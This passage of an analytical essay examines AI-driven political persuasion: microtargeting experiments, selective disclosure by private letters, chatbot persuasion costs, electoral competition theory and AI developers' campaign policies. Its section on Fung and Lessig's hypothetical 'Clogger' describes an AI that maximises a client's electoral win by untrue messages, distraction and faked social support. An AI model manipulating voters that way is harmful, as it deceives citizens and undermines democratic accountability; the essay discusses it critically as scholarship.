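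The pattern was clearest on support for NATO, where the wrongly tailored texts moved opinion by 1 point, the correctly tailored ones by 5.6 and the generic ones by 8.4. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have made tailoring look very effective on this issue.

Simchon and colleagues tested whether people rate ads higher when the ads fit their openness to experience, meaning their appetite for new things. British participants each rated ten ads. Some were real Facebook ads, and others had been rewritten by GPT-3 or ChatGPT for people high or low in openness. Ratings fell as the mismatch between ad and reader grew. The drop was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the real ads, even though the researchers had picked the ten pairs that differed most. For GPT-3's versions, the drop could have been due to chance. These results suggest that a poor fit weakens an ad,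 but they don't show that a well-fitting ad works better than one written for everyone.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in charity appeals. Appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person did worst in both of its experiments, while correctly fitted appeals raised more than generic ones in only one.

Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive each ad seemed, but did not test whether anyone's opinion had changed. From their data they simulated 100,000 people and estimated that a perfectly matched ad would persuade 2,490 more of them than a typically mismatched one, counting a person as persuaded if their rating passed the middle of a five-point scale. They cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are informative but do not show how many votes an ad would change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026)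 describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

Salvi and colleagues did measure opinions. In their main result, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than a human debater without such data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as evidence of what personalisation adds, but the comparison also replaces a person with an AI system. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were already an estimated 21.9% higher than the human debaters'. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. When the tailored and untailored versions of GPT-4 differed in persuasiveness, the tailored version would be the more persuasive one about 60% of the time.

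That is a real advantage if it holds up, but it rests on 300 debates and was barely statistically significant. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, even the advantage over human debaters could have been due to chance. Human debaters given the same personal data gained no measurable advantage from it.

The much smaller gain in the *Levers* experiments is harder to explain because they also used conversations. The chatbot without personal data was probably tailoring its arguments to people's replies anyway, but GPT-4 could do the same in the debates. Message length may explain some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so personal data may have helped it choose which argument to make. A chatbot with room for twenty claims has less need to choose, because it can include arguments that appeal to different people.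 This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by varying both the length of the replies and the amount of personal data.

### Guessing what voters like, and testing it

Most of the AI systems in these experiments had to guess what a person with certain traits would find convincing. Argyle and colleagues asked a model to summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence, and found that the arguments in the generic and tailored messages largely overlapped. In tailoring the messages, GPT-4 had mostly changed how it presented the case. The experiments could reliably detect a gain of 2 points or more, so a gain of half a point, as in *Levers*, would have gone unnoticed.

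Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the guesses may be poor because GPT-4 doesn't know what people in a narrow group think, or because it knows only the group's most common opinion and writes to a stereotype. Messages fitted to nine traits did no better than messages fitted to one. It is also possible that the best case for a policy is the same for nearly everybody.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that asking which methods of personalisation work, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether personalisation works at all. A system with personal data can do everything a system without it can, and more, but in practice it may choose badly. Hackenburg and Margetts found that on sanctions against China, GPT-4's generic messages moved opinion by 11.9 points and its tailored ones by only 7.3. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with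 two critics that their result doesn't prove AI systems incapable of useful tailoring.

Tappin and colleagues tested which ads work on which people instead of guessing. The first phase had more than 23,000 participants, most of whom watched one of many video ads for an immigration bill or for a universal basic income. The researchers used the participants' answers to train a machine-learning model to predict which ads would work best on which viewers. In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw the ad that had done best overall, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on them. The content of the ads was fixed, so the study tested matching ads to people, not writing new ones.

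The matched ads did better than the best single ad, but matching on several traits worked no better than matching on one, such as party affiliation. The gain also differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. If the best single ad moves opinion by 3 points, a 70% gain adds only about 2 more. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar method with five ads attacking Joe Biden, but compared the matched ads with random ones, which are easier to beat than the best.

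The mayoral candidate would therefore probably gain little by asking an AI system to rewrite her leaflet for every voter's age and occupation. She might gain more from testing messages, perhaps using only a list of who rents, but she would need a large sample to measure the differences.

### Winning with policies that most voters oppose

All these experiments measure how much a message changes someone's opinion. A campaign can also gain by deciding what each voter finds out, even if nobody changes their mind about any policy.

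Suppose the mayoral candidate's city has five voters. A rents her home, B runs a shop and C has children at school. Each likes a different one of the candidate's three policies and dislikes the other two. D and E dislike all three, so four of the five voters oppose each policy. The candidate's rival would change nothing. In the table, a voter scores each policy she knows about as 1 if she likes it and minus 1 if she dislikes it, and she supports the candidate if the total is above zero.

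| Voter | Apartments | Lower rates | School levy | Total | Vote with private letters | Vote with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | For | Against |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | For | Against |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | For | Against |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Against | Against |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Against | Against |

If A, B and C each hear only about the policy they like and vote on it, the candidate wins by 3 to 2. If everyone knows the whole programme, she loses by 5 to 0. She hasn't lied to anyone, and the letters might be no more persuasive than a generic leaflet. So a finding that tailoring adds half a point, or nothing, doesn't show that private letters are harmless.

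The result depends on A, B and C drawing no conclusions from what the letters leave out. A real renter would suspect that a candidate for mayor has more than one policy. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's estimation, that she would dislike any policy the letter doesn't mention. With two such policies, she expects a total of

$$1 + 2(1-2p) = 3 - 4p,$$

which is above zero as long as $p$ is less than three quarters. She can be fairly suspicious and still support the candidate. If she knew that four voters in five disliked each policy, she might set $p$ at 0.8 and vote against her, but the campaign is hardly going to tell her that.

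The candidate's defeat under full information depends on voters giving all three policies equal weight. If A cares about apartments $w$ times as much as she cares about each of the other two policies, her total is $w - 2$, and she supports the candidate whenever $w$ is more than 2. If B and C feel equally strongly about their own policies, the candidate wins by 3 to 2 even when every voter knows all three policies.

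In that case most voters prefer her whole programme to the alternative, even though each part of it is unpopular, and she has cheated nobody by sending the private letters. Politicians have long built majorities from groups that want different things. In 1980, Ronald Reagan's campaign used private polls to find positions he shared with particular groups, and stressed social policy to born-again Christians and economic policy to high-income voters. Before objecting to such a coalition, one would have to know whether its members would still have joined if they had seen the rest of the programme.

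The private-letter strategy is also fragile. If C learns about the other two policies, the candidate loses by 3 to 2. If C learns about only one of them, C's total falls to zero, and if C then stays home, the vote is tied at 2 to 2. In a city of 100,000 voters with the same proportions, the three groups would have 60,000 members, and the candidate would need more than 50,000 of their votes. More than five in six members would have to read their own letter, believe it and hear nothing else, so a newspaper article that reached 10,001 of them would defeat the candidate.

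A candidate who starts with close to half the vote needs to keep far fewer people uninformed. Donald Trump carried Michigan by 10,704 votes, according to an article from FEPS, a European think tank.

Publishing all three letters would undo the strategy if enough people read them or heard about them. The rival could also undo it by writing to the shopkeepers, and any parent who supports him could tell him about the levy. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe a real case from Oregon's 2008 Senate race. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an abortion-rights group that used a survey to find voters who shared its views, then wrote to tell them that the sitting senator didn't. The mailing changed how people voted. A ban on targeted messages would have stopped this mailing too, even though it gave voters a fact that mattered to them and that they evidently hadn't known or considered.

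### Relevance and common debate

The best argument for targeting is that people learn about issues that concern them. FEPS gives the example of a nurse, who may hear plenty about inflation and budgets in a national campaign but nothing about hospital staffing. Mass campaigns usually concentrate on a few big issues, but a party that can write to nurses separately can raise others too, so the campaign as a whole may cover more subjects.

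But the nurse may hear only about hospitals, and only from parties that already suit her. FEPS calls this the fragmentation of the public sphere. Unlike the problem in the five-voter example, it would remain even if every voter knew the full programme. The renters would know that the levy existed but would never have heard the arguments for it, so they would have little to say to a parent who asked them to pay.

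Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Parties Target?*, examined 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections in 95 countries and found targeting nearly everywhere, but this doesn't show how different the ads were. If AI systems mostly rephrase the same argument, as GPT-4 did for Argyle and colleagues, two neighbours who received different versions could still discuss it sensibly. They would have less to discuss together if the campaign had told the system to write to one about rents and the other about schools.

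If a party's letter to a nurse also set out its other policies, and the party published its other letters online, the letter would still be relevant to the nurse and voters would still have a common debate. But the letter would be longer, and some recipients would stop reading after the first paragraph.

### Messages that rivals cannot answer

FEPS imagines a party that promises a student more money for education, paid for by cutting state pensions, and promises a pensioner the opposite. Neither sees the other's message. One of these promises must be false, so the party is acting worse than the mayoral candidate, who intends to keep all of hers. Private messages make the lie safer because the people best placed to expose it don't receive both versions.

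Defenders can reply that targeted messages need not be secret. Votta and colleagues were able to study millions of targeted ads, and rivals and journalists can do the same on a smaller scale. Only the campaigns and their suppliers, if anyone, have a comparable collection of campaign letters, text messages and chatbot conversations. So the objection applies much more strongly to private letters and chatbot conversations than to ads on a platform that keeps copies.

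Even when a political ad is public, it may be unclear who saw it. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) covers more than 80,000 ads from the 2021 German election. The audiences that parties chose differed significantly from the people who received the ads, and the platform's delivery system favoured populist parties. A rival who wants to answer an ad needs to know whom to address, but in this case even the campaign that paid for the ad may not have known who received it.

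Another remedy is to warn voters. In three studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings on ads fitted to their personality, but the ads kept a persuasive advantage. Simchon and colleagues cite other research in which ads became less effective once people learned that advertisers had used their data in ways they found unacceptable. The content of a warning may therefore affect how well it works.

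A warning still helps the shopkeeper less than copies of the other letters would, because he can't learn from it that the candidate plans a levy or what she promised the parents.

### Voters who are not worth a message

In the five-voter example, the campaign has no reason to write to D and E, because nothing it could truthfully say would win them over and contacting them might only remind them to vote. *Preaching to the choirs* (2026) reports that real parties seem to use online targeting more to mobilise existing supporters than to persuade new ones, though most of the research comes from the United States, where turnout is low and partisanship is strong. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) describes a computer simulation in which targeted campaigns gained by concentrating on voters who already liked the candidate.

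Choosing whom to talk to saves effort and can bring large returns. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact in general elections persuades very few people on average, but they mention a Senate race in which targeting helped campaigners gain 9.3 votes per hundred conversations.

Campaigns also use targeting to bring people to the polls, which most supporters of democracy would count in its favour. FEPS cites a study by Katherine Haenschen and Jay Jennings in which online ads raised turnout among young voters in competitive districts, though the ads affected fewer than 2% of voters. The same tools can also discourage people from voting. According to On Wisconsin, the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, Young Mie Kim and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans to install an app that recorded the ads they saw before the 2016 election. Those who saw Facebook ads designed to discourage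 voting were 1.9% less likely to vote. The advertisers chose who would see these ads, so some of the difference may come from who those people were rather than from the ads.

Voters whom campaigns ignore get no leaflets, and because nobody asks for their support, nobody has to find out what they want. This conflicts with Shapiro's hope that competition will make parties respond to as many people as possible. It also conflicts with the deliberative idea that a mayor owes reasons to everyone she will govern, including D and E, who will pay the levy like everybody else.

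Cheap AI writing doesn't solve the problem, because the cost of writing was never the main reason for leaving out D and E. Even a free message hurts the campaign if it rouses an opponent. A chatbot on a public website does more for D and E because they can start the conversation themselves, but the campaign would have to let the chatbot answer people whose votes the campaign doesn't expect to win.

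### Small parties and personal data

Targeting may let a party that can't afford television reach the few thousand people who care about its cause. If it had to address the whole country, it might never be heard, so a general ban on targeting would tend to help parties that are already well known. AI systems also save a small party the cost of a writer for every audience. Simchon and colleagues describe this as democratising the technique, though they expect the benefits to go to whoever can deliver messages to very large populations.

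FEPS lists the advantages that money still buys, including more data, better analysts and higher bids for advertising space. The experiments suggest that message testing is another. Using an AI system to predict what a voter will like is cheap, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The method that did best required a test with more than 23,000 people, which few small parties could afford.

Parties could share the cost of targeting. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* mentions a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 parties, that combined polls with municipal and other data to find where the parties' actual and potential supporters lived. This helps parties that couldn't do the work alone, but it also leaves one organisation with detailed information about where each party's support lies across the country.

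People can reasonably object to such maps even if the messages based on them persuade nobody. FEPS warns that collecting data on every citizen's preferences threatens the secret ballot, and a support score already estimates how somebody votes. Campaigns can also infer voters' traits without asking about them. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a computer judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did. A voter who liked a band's page had not agreed to let a campaign assess their personality.

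Campaigns usually defend collecting data by saying that it makes their messages more relevant. The experiments support this only for small amounts of data, since extra traits added nothing measurable. A campaign that knows who rents has a good reason to write to renters about apartments, but it would have trouble explaining why it needs to infer their anxieties. Detailed records have other uses, such as predicting who will vote, but these make the campaign more efficient and do little for the people the records describe.

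The small effects don't excuse fitting messages to personality either. If it is wrong to target a renter's anxiety with a letter meant to frighten her, it is still wrong when the letter doesn't work. But the weak results are a reason not to treat such letters as an emergency, and a practical reason for campaigns not to bother with them.

The chatbot can give a shopkeeper relevant answers without having a file on him, because he can tell it what he sells and what worries him. He decides what to reveal, and he gets an answer in return. If the campaign then stores his worries under his name and uses them to choose which letter to send him next year, it has the same kind of file as before, but more detailed and in his own words.

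## Whether electoral competition still works when persuasion is cheap

Suppose that rents rise during the mayor's first term, and that this would normally lower her vote share by 2 percentage points. If her campaign can win those points back with messages that her opponent can't match, she loses no votes overall and has no electoral reason to prevent another rise. If it can win back only a tenth of a point, she still has to worry about rents. Competitive democrats who, like Shapiro, expect the fear of defeat to discipline leaders should therefore ask how much more persuasive one campaign can be than its rival, and how that advantage compares with the votes a leader loses by governing badly. These questions matter more than the total amount of persuasion in an election.

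### When rival messages cancel out

The opponent can use cheap AI writing too, so the two campaigns may offset each other. A campaign's effect on the vote is roughly the share of voters it reaches ($r$), times the shift among those voters ($s$), times the fraction of the shift that lasts until election day ($f$). The mayor's net gain over her opponent is then

$$r_M s_M f_M - r_O s_O f_O.$$

When both campaigns use a better AI model, it magnifies any advantage one of them already has. If the model doubles the shift each campaign produces, a 0.1-point advantage for the mayor grows to 0.2 points. The difference stays at zero if the two campaigns are equally good.

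For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave participants competing frames on issues including urban growth. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration over others. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it. This is somewhat encouraging for a candidate with a good argument and little money. But two messages cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and a strong frame in this research is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is sound.

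Timing also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when competing messages arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. So two equally good campaigns may not cancel out if only one can afford to reach voters on the final weekend.

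The effects of two campaigns can cancel out in the vote count even if no voter has heard both sides. Suppose the mayor reaches only renters and moves them 4 points towards her, while her opponent reaches only owners and moves them 4 points away. If the groups are the same size, the overall result doesn't change. But renters and owners are now 8 points further apart, and neither group has heard an answer to what it was told. If the opponent's best evidence is that rents have gone up, renters may never see it, although it concerns them most.

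Przeworski could accept this, because the parties still have an even chance of winning. On Shapiro's view it is a failure, because criticism has to reach the voters who would act on it. For that to happen, the mayor's opponent needs to know what the mayor is telling renters and be able to reach them too.

### What happens in real elections

Campaigns have found it very hard to change votes outside experiments with paid participants. Simon and Altay (2025) review the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns randomly chose which voters to contact, and estimated that the average effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which also found an average effect of zero.

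Simon and Altay also describe a study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had small effects on who turned out to vote. In another large experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no change in turnout, political knowledge or feelings about the candidates.

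These results could mean that the two sides' messages cancel out, or that the messages do almost nothing. The removal experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it took away both sides' ads at once and both explanations predict no change. Kalla and Broockman's estimate is for one more contact on top of everything else voters hear, so it doesn't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning. The 754 ads are more informative because they added messages for only one side. Their small effect suggests that ordinary ads are weak, but it doesn't show how well a conversation would work.

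Simon and Altay conclude that AI had little influence on the national elections of 2023 and 2024 compared with older problems, such as politicians' willingness to lie. Voters already had party loyalties, and most political messages failed to get their attention. Some commentators had predicted that AI would wreck these elections, which were held in countries with nearly half the world's population.

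But campaigns had also made little use of AI for persuasion. After the 2024 American election, Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams had used AI for routine work such as drafting emails and organising events. Only a handful had used it for conversations with voters or large-scale data analysis. Many staff lacked the skills to do more, and their organisations gave them little guidance. AI didn't have the effects many people feared in the 2024 elections, but those elections are a weak test of what it could do in a campaign that used it fully.

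Part of Simon and Altay's case is also out of date. They wrote in 2025 that AI systems were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but experiments have since found newer models more persuasive than both ads and expert debaters. Their point about attention is unaffected, because people still have to be willing to talk to a chatbot before it can persuade them.

By the 2026 midterms, campaigns were using AI more widely, for ads, letters and text conversations with voters. This wider use doesn't show what effect AI had. Analysts doubted that AI-generated ads had been pivotal, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement. David Kloiber's defeat in Kentucky doesn't show that his letters had no effect, since he might have lost by more without them.

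To measure the effect, a campaign would have to test its chatbot on real voters against a control group, as it does with other messages. Campaigns have good reasons to run such tests and to keep the results from their rivals.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known estimate of what AI persuasion costs. In two experiments with more than 10,000 participants, chatbots built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as videos did. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later.

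They then estimated the cost of getting the attention that was assumed in the experiments. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. For the video, they used the price that campaign professionals gave for unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded person |
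|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, while a video would keep only 1%. The 1% came from the most pessimistic of 12 experts they had surveyed, and the median estimate was 14%.

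If a video keeps a fraction $q$ of its survey effect, the cost per persuaded person is

$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.05\,q} = \frac{\$1}{q}.$$

The cost is $100 if a video keeps 1% of its survey effect and about $7 if it keeps 14%. At slightly more than 2%, the video becomes cheaper than any of the chatbot methods in the table.

There were reasons for choosing a low figure, since field experiments find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Discounting the chatbot less is also fair, because people who answer it are at least paying attention. But assuming it keeps its full effect is generous, since the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the Prolific users in the experiments. If the chatbot kept half its effect, the cheapest method would cost about $96 per persuaded person. "Persuaded" here means supporting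 a tuition policy. Chatbots have moved opinions of presidential candidates much less, so a vote for a candidate would presumably cost more.

AI has made it cheap to write to voters and answer them, but not to get their attention. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each unpaid conversation, about five cents of it on running the AI and the rest on advertising. A free language model would therefore have cut their cost by little more than 1%, unless it also persuaded more people or persuaded them more strongly.

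Chatbots were also harder to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so recruiting all of them would persuade about 5,500 people at the assumed rate. The paid Meta ad reached 8,253 people and produced 102 conversations. If all 100,000 voters in a city saw the ad and responded at that rate, about 1,200 would talk to the mayor's chatbot. She could pay for ten times as many conversations for about $32,000, but too few voters would want one.

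### When a small shift decides an election

Suppose, generously, that a campaign's AI messages reach 10% of voters, win over 3 more of every 100 people they reach, and keep half of those gains until election day. The average shift in the vote is

$$3 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.15 \text{ percentage points}.$$

In a city of 100,000 voters, that is 150 people. If they would all otherwise have voted for the opponent, he loses 150 votes and the mayor gains 150, so her lead grows by 300. If they would otherwise have stayed home, her lead grows by only 150.

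This difference could have mattered in Michigan in 2016, where Donald Trump won by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million. A shift of 0.15 points would have involved about 7,200 people. If they had all switched from Trump to Hillary Clinton, his lead would have fallen by 14,400 votes and she would have won the state, but he would still have won if they had been Clinton supporters who would otherwise have stayed home.

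The calculation assumes that Trump's campaign did nothing comparable. If it had used the same methods and reached 8% of voters, the net shift would have been 0.03 points, or about 1,440 people, too few to change the result. The calculation also counts changed votes, while the candidate experiments measured changes in ratings, which may not change anyone's vote.

So an AI campaign could decide an election that would otherwise be nearly tied, especially if the other side couldn't respond in time. If a few close seats decide who controls a legislature, the effects would reach beyond those districts. But 0.15 points is a small part of the 2 points the mayor stood to lose over rents. At this size, AI persuasion would sometimes change who wins, but leaders would still lose votes for governing badly.

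Electoral competition is more vulnerable where voters have no firm opinions. Chatbots arguing about a little-known ballot measure produced double-digit shifts. With the same reach and decay, a 10-point shift would move the total by half a point. Local races and ballot measures also get less news coverage, so voters are less likely to hear a rebuttal from anyone else.

### Unequal campaigns

Cheaper persuasion helps poorer candidates in one respect, because a candidate who couldn't afford a writer can now get a competent leaflet for almost nothing. But once both sides are campaigning, a lower price can increase the richer side's lead.

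A price cut for both candidates favours the one with more money until that candidate runs out of people to persuade. Suppose the mayor has $500,000 to spend, her opponent has $50,000, and each persuaded voter costs $50. She persuades 10,000 people and he persuades 1,000, a difference of 9,000. If the price falls to $25, they persuade 20,000 and 2,000, and the difference grows to 18,000. She would probably run out of persuadable people before he did, and her advantage would then stop growing.

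Campaigns can have unequal access to data and AI models as well as money. Simon and Altay point out that large parties can combine state records, purchased data and their own digital traces, while smaller parties often can't afford voter lists or much canvassing. Platforms may also charge political advertisers different prices. The choice of AI model could widen these gaps, since some models were noticeably more persuasive than others in the experiments. If only one of two campaigns with equal budgets had access to the best model, their messages would be less likely to cancel out.

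A losing party may also blame AI for a defeat that AI didn't cause. Simon worries that people will stop trusting elections if they believe politicians use AI to meddle in them, even if this hardly ever happens. In Przeworski's account, losers accept defeat because they expect a fair chance next time. If they wrongly believe that AI has made the winners unbeatable, they have as much reason to stop following the rules as they would if they were right.

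### Clogger against Dogger

The political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagine an AI system called Clogger in *How AI Could Take Over Elections—And Undermine Democracy* (Scientific American, 2023). Clogger's only objective is to maximise its client's chance of winning an election. It writes personal messages to every voter and adapts them to each reply. It improves through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from feedback on its actions.

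Clogger's messages needn't be about politics. It might distract an opponent's supporters with news about their favourite sport, or run an advertisement for incontinence products alongside the opponent's message. It might manipulate people's social media groups so that their friends and family appear to support its client. It selects messages for their ability to win votes, regardless of whether they are true. Nobody can see which strategies it uses.

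If one party used Clogger, the other would have to respond with its own machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger. The party with the better machine would then win. There would still be speeches, ads and an honest count, but they argue that the election would no longer be democratic. The new president might carry out the party's programme, even though it had little to do with why people voted, or might do whatever the machine predicted would win the next election.

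A competitive theorist can reply that better campaigns have always beaten worse ones. Republicans long had better direct mail than Democrats, but that didn't mean mailing lists governed the country. Clogger's objective isn't new either. Schumpeter described policies as a by-product of the struggle for office, so a machine built only to win votes does what he thought politicians already did.

We can test this reply by imagining that the candidates swap machines. Suppose that without any machines, voters angry about rents would give the mayor's opponent a 4-point win. If having the better machine adds 1 point to a candidate's margin, the opponent wins with either machine. The better machine then decides little besides close races, like a good advertising budget. If it adds 6 points, whoever has it wins, and the voters' anger about rents makes no difference to who wins. The reply holds only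 in the first case, which is much closer to the evidence from real elections.

Clogger would also be harder to train than a chess program, which gets a result after every game. Ballots are secret and elections are rare, so Clogger would have to be trained on substitutes for votes, such as replies and survey answers. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, so a machine trained to change opinions might not win more votes. Simon and Altay cite research in which voters disliked heavily tailored messages, which could backfire when they came from a party the voter didn't already support.

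Fung and Lessig suggest a disclaimer telling voters that, by Clogger's estimate, a message raises their chance of voting for its client by 0.0002%. They invented the figure, but it gives a sense of scale. If such effects simply added up, 750 messages, about as many as voters received in the eight-month advertising study, would raise one person's chance by 0.15 percentage points.

They expect that once such machines work, competition will make them almost irresistible to campaigns. This is plausible, but campaigns may adopt them more slowly than they imply, since American party strategists have often overruled their own data models on gut feeling or a candidate's preferences.

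Competitive theorists would disagree about a working Clogger. Przeworski could accept it as long as either party might have the better machine next time, since his argument would hold even if a coin toss decided elections. Shapiro would have to ask what the machine advised its client to do in office, because competition disciplines leaders only while governing well remains a better way to win votes than talking about it. If building apartments were the cheapest way to win votes, the machine would recommend building them, and voters would benefit even though it was designed only to win. It would recommend messages about apartments instead if those were cheaper.

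### Leaders who reshape opinion between elections

Clogger persuades voters to choose a candidate, but a government may also want to change what the public thinks about policy. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a mathematical model of leaders, called "elites", who can spend resources to do this. These elites may be public-spirited or selfish.

In each period, the elite in power must adopt whichever of two policies the majority supports, and can choose between them only if the public is exactly divided. Let $p$ be the share of the public that supports policy 1, such as allowing apartments near stations, while the rest support policy 0, which forbids them. The elite gains $H$ whenever the policy it currently wants takes effect, but it may want a different policy later as circumstances change. Changing public support from $p$ to $p'$ costs $c(p'-p)$, and the cost rises faster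 than the distance, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

Kunievsky defines $\Delta$ as the shift in opinion at which persuasion costs as much as the policy is worth, so that $c(\Delta)=H$. In an invented example where $H=1$ and $c=25(p'-p)^2$, the value of $\Delta$ is 0.2, so an elite that considers only the present would pay to move opinion by up to 20 points.

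Kunievsky proves that a single elite permanently in power never moves opinion away from an even split. Suppose 65% of people want apartments and the elite wants to forbid them. It pays 0.56 to bring support down to 50%, gains 1, and stops there because more persuasion would be a waste. An even split also lets the elite allow apartments later without persuading anybody, if it changes its mind. Cheaper persuasion lets the elite move opinion towards an even split faster.

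Two elites who take turns in power face another problem, because a public that is easy for one to move is easy for the other to move back. In Kunievsky's model they always want opposite policies, and only the one in office can change opinion. Suppose 60% of people support apartments, the mayor's party wants them, and there is a 90% chance that it will still want them next term, when its rival governs. If the mayor leaves opinion alone, the rival can bring support down to 50% for 0.25 and forbid apartments. But if she first spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, the rival would have to spend 1 to gain 1, and in the model it doesn't bother. Counting next term as much as this one, her expected total is

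$$1 - 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.65,$$

compared with 1 if she does nothing. Kunievsky calls such a position a semi-lock. Here, rivalry gives a leader a reason to build agreement.

Cheaper persuasion can mean that a semi-lock needs a larger majority, or it can make one impossible. If the cost falls to a quarter of the original, the mayor has to raise support to 90% to deter her rival, which costs her 0.56 but is still worthwhile. If it falls below about a sixth, her rival could afford to win back even a unanimous city, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, opinion then moves towards an even split, because each side wants to be able to win a majority cheaply when its turn comes. When persuasion is expensive, large majorities can last because neither side will pay to change them. Kunievsky proves the one-elite result, but the long-contest results come from numerical calculations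 with particular costs and payoffs.

Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean only how evenly opinion is divided. In his model, a city that splits 50 to 50 over apartments is as polarised as possible even if neighbours disagree amicably, and a city where 90% of people hate the other 10% is hardly polarised. He also leaves out the damage division can do, such as political violence or an inability to solve common problems.

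For competitive theory, the model's most important omission is the election. The two elites take turns on a fixed schedule, whatever the public thinks of them, so the model can't show whether voters would remove a leader who governed badly. The elite out of office also says nothing, whereas a real opposition would answer the mayor's messages as she sent them. That would make opinion more expensive to move, and the two sides' messages might again cancel out, which the model excludes. Its voters also don't learn from experience, as real renters do from their rents. And opinion stays where the elites put it, although in experiments most of the effect of an AI conversation had faded within months, so a mayor who wanted a semi-lock might have to keep paying to maintain it.

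The usual defence of electoral competition assumes that leaders want as much support as they can get for their policies. Kunievsky points out that a leader who expects to change course may instead prefer a public that is nearly divided. This leads to the odd but testable prediction that a government secure in office, with a comfortable majority behind a policy it likes, should sometimes spend money to make that policy less popular.

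## What AI developers allow, and how election law compares

Anyone who uses a commercial AI system accepts the developer's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. This policy may affect the mayoral candidate sooner than election law does, because the company can close her account without going to court. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both let campaigns use their models for some purposes. OpenAI forbids mass-producing campaign messages, even honest ones. Anthropic used to forbid all campaigning and now mostly forbids deception.

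### OpenAI: a speech but not an email

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page explaining the company's usage policies, defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to all users, including both a candidate's staff and a supporter who runs his own mailing list.

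OpenAI uses examples rather than a numerical threshold to show what counts as scaled messaging. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft or edit a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver, and to think up slogans for that person to use. It may also use ChatGPT to summarise polls, prepare internal briefings, and analyse data for budgets, policy or trends. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or personalised ads. OpenAI forbids messages written for individuals or segments "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It also forbids using ChatGPT to choose which voter should receive which message or to run a public chatbot that talks with voters, donors or reporters.

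In OpenAI's examples, a candidate may get help with a speech that a million people will watch, but not with an email to her donors. The difference is that somebody has to deliver the speech. The examples therefore suggest that the number of recipients isn't what matters most, despite the word "scaled" in the rule. Deliberative democrats have a reason to care about who delivers a message, since they want a candidate who can answer for her words. OpenAI doesn't give that reason, though, and its rule doesn't follow deliberative standards very closely.

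Suppose the candidate invites only shopkeepers to a meeting. Going by OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT is allowed to help her write a speech about lower business rates that omits the school levy, but not to write the three published versions of her programme. Those are segmented messages for distribution, even though anybody could read and compare them. Neither theory of democracy gives much reason to prefer the closed meeting. The shopkeepers could question her there, but only about policies they had heard of.

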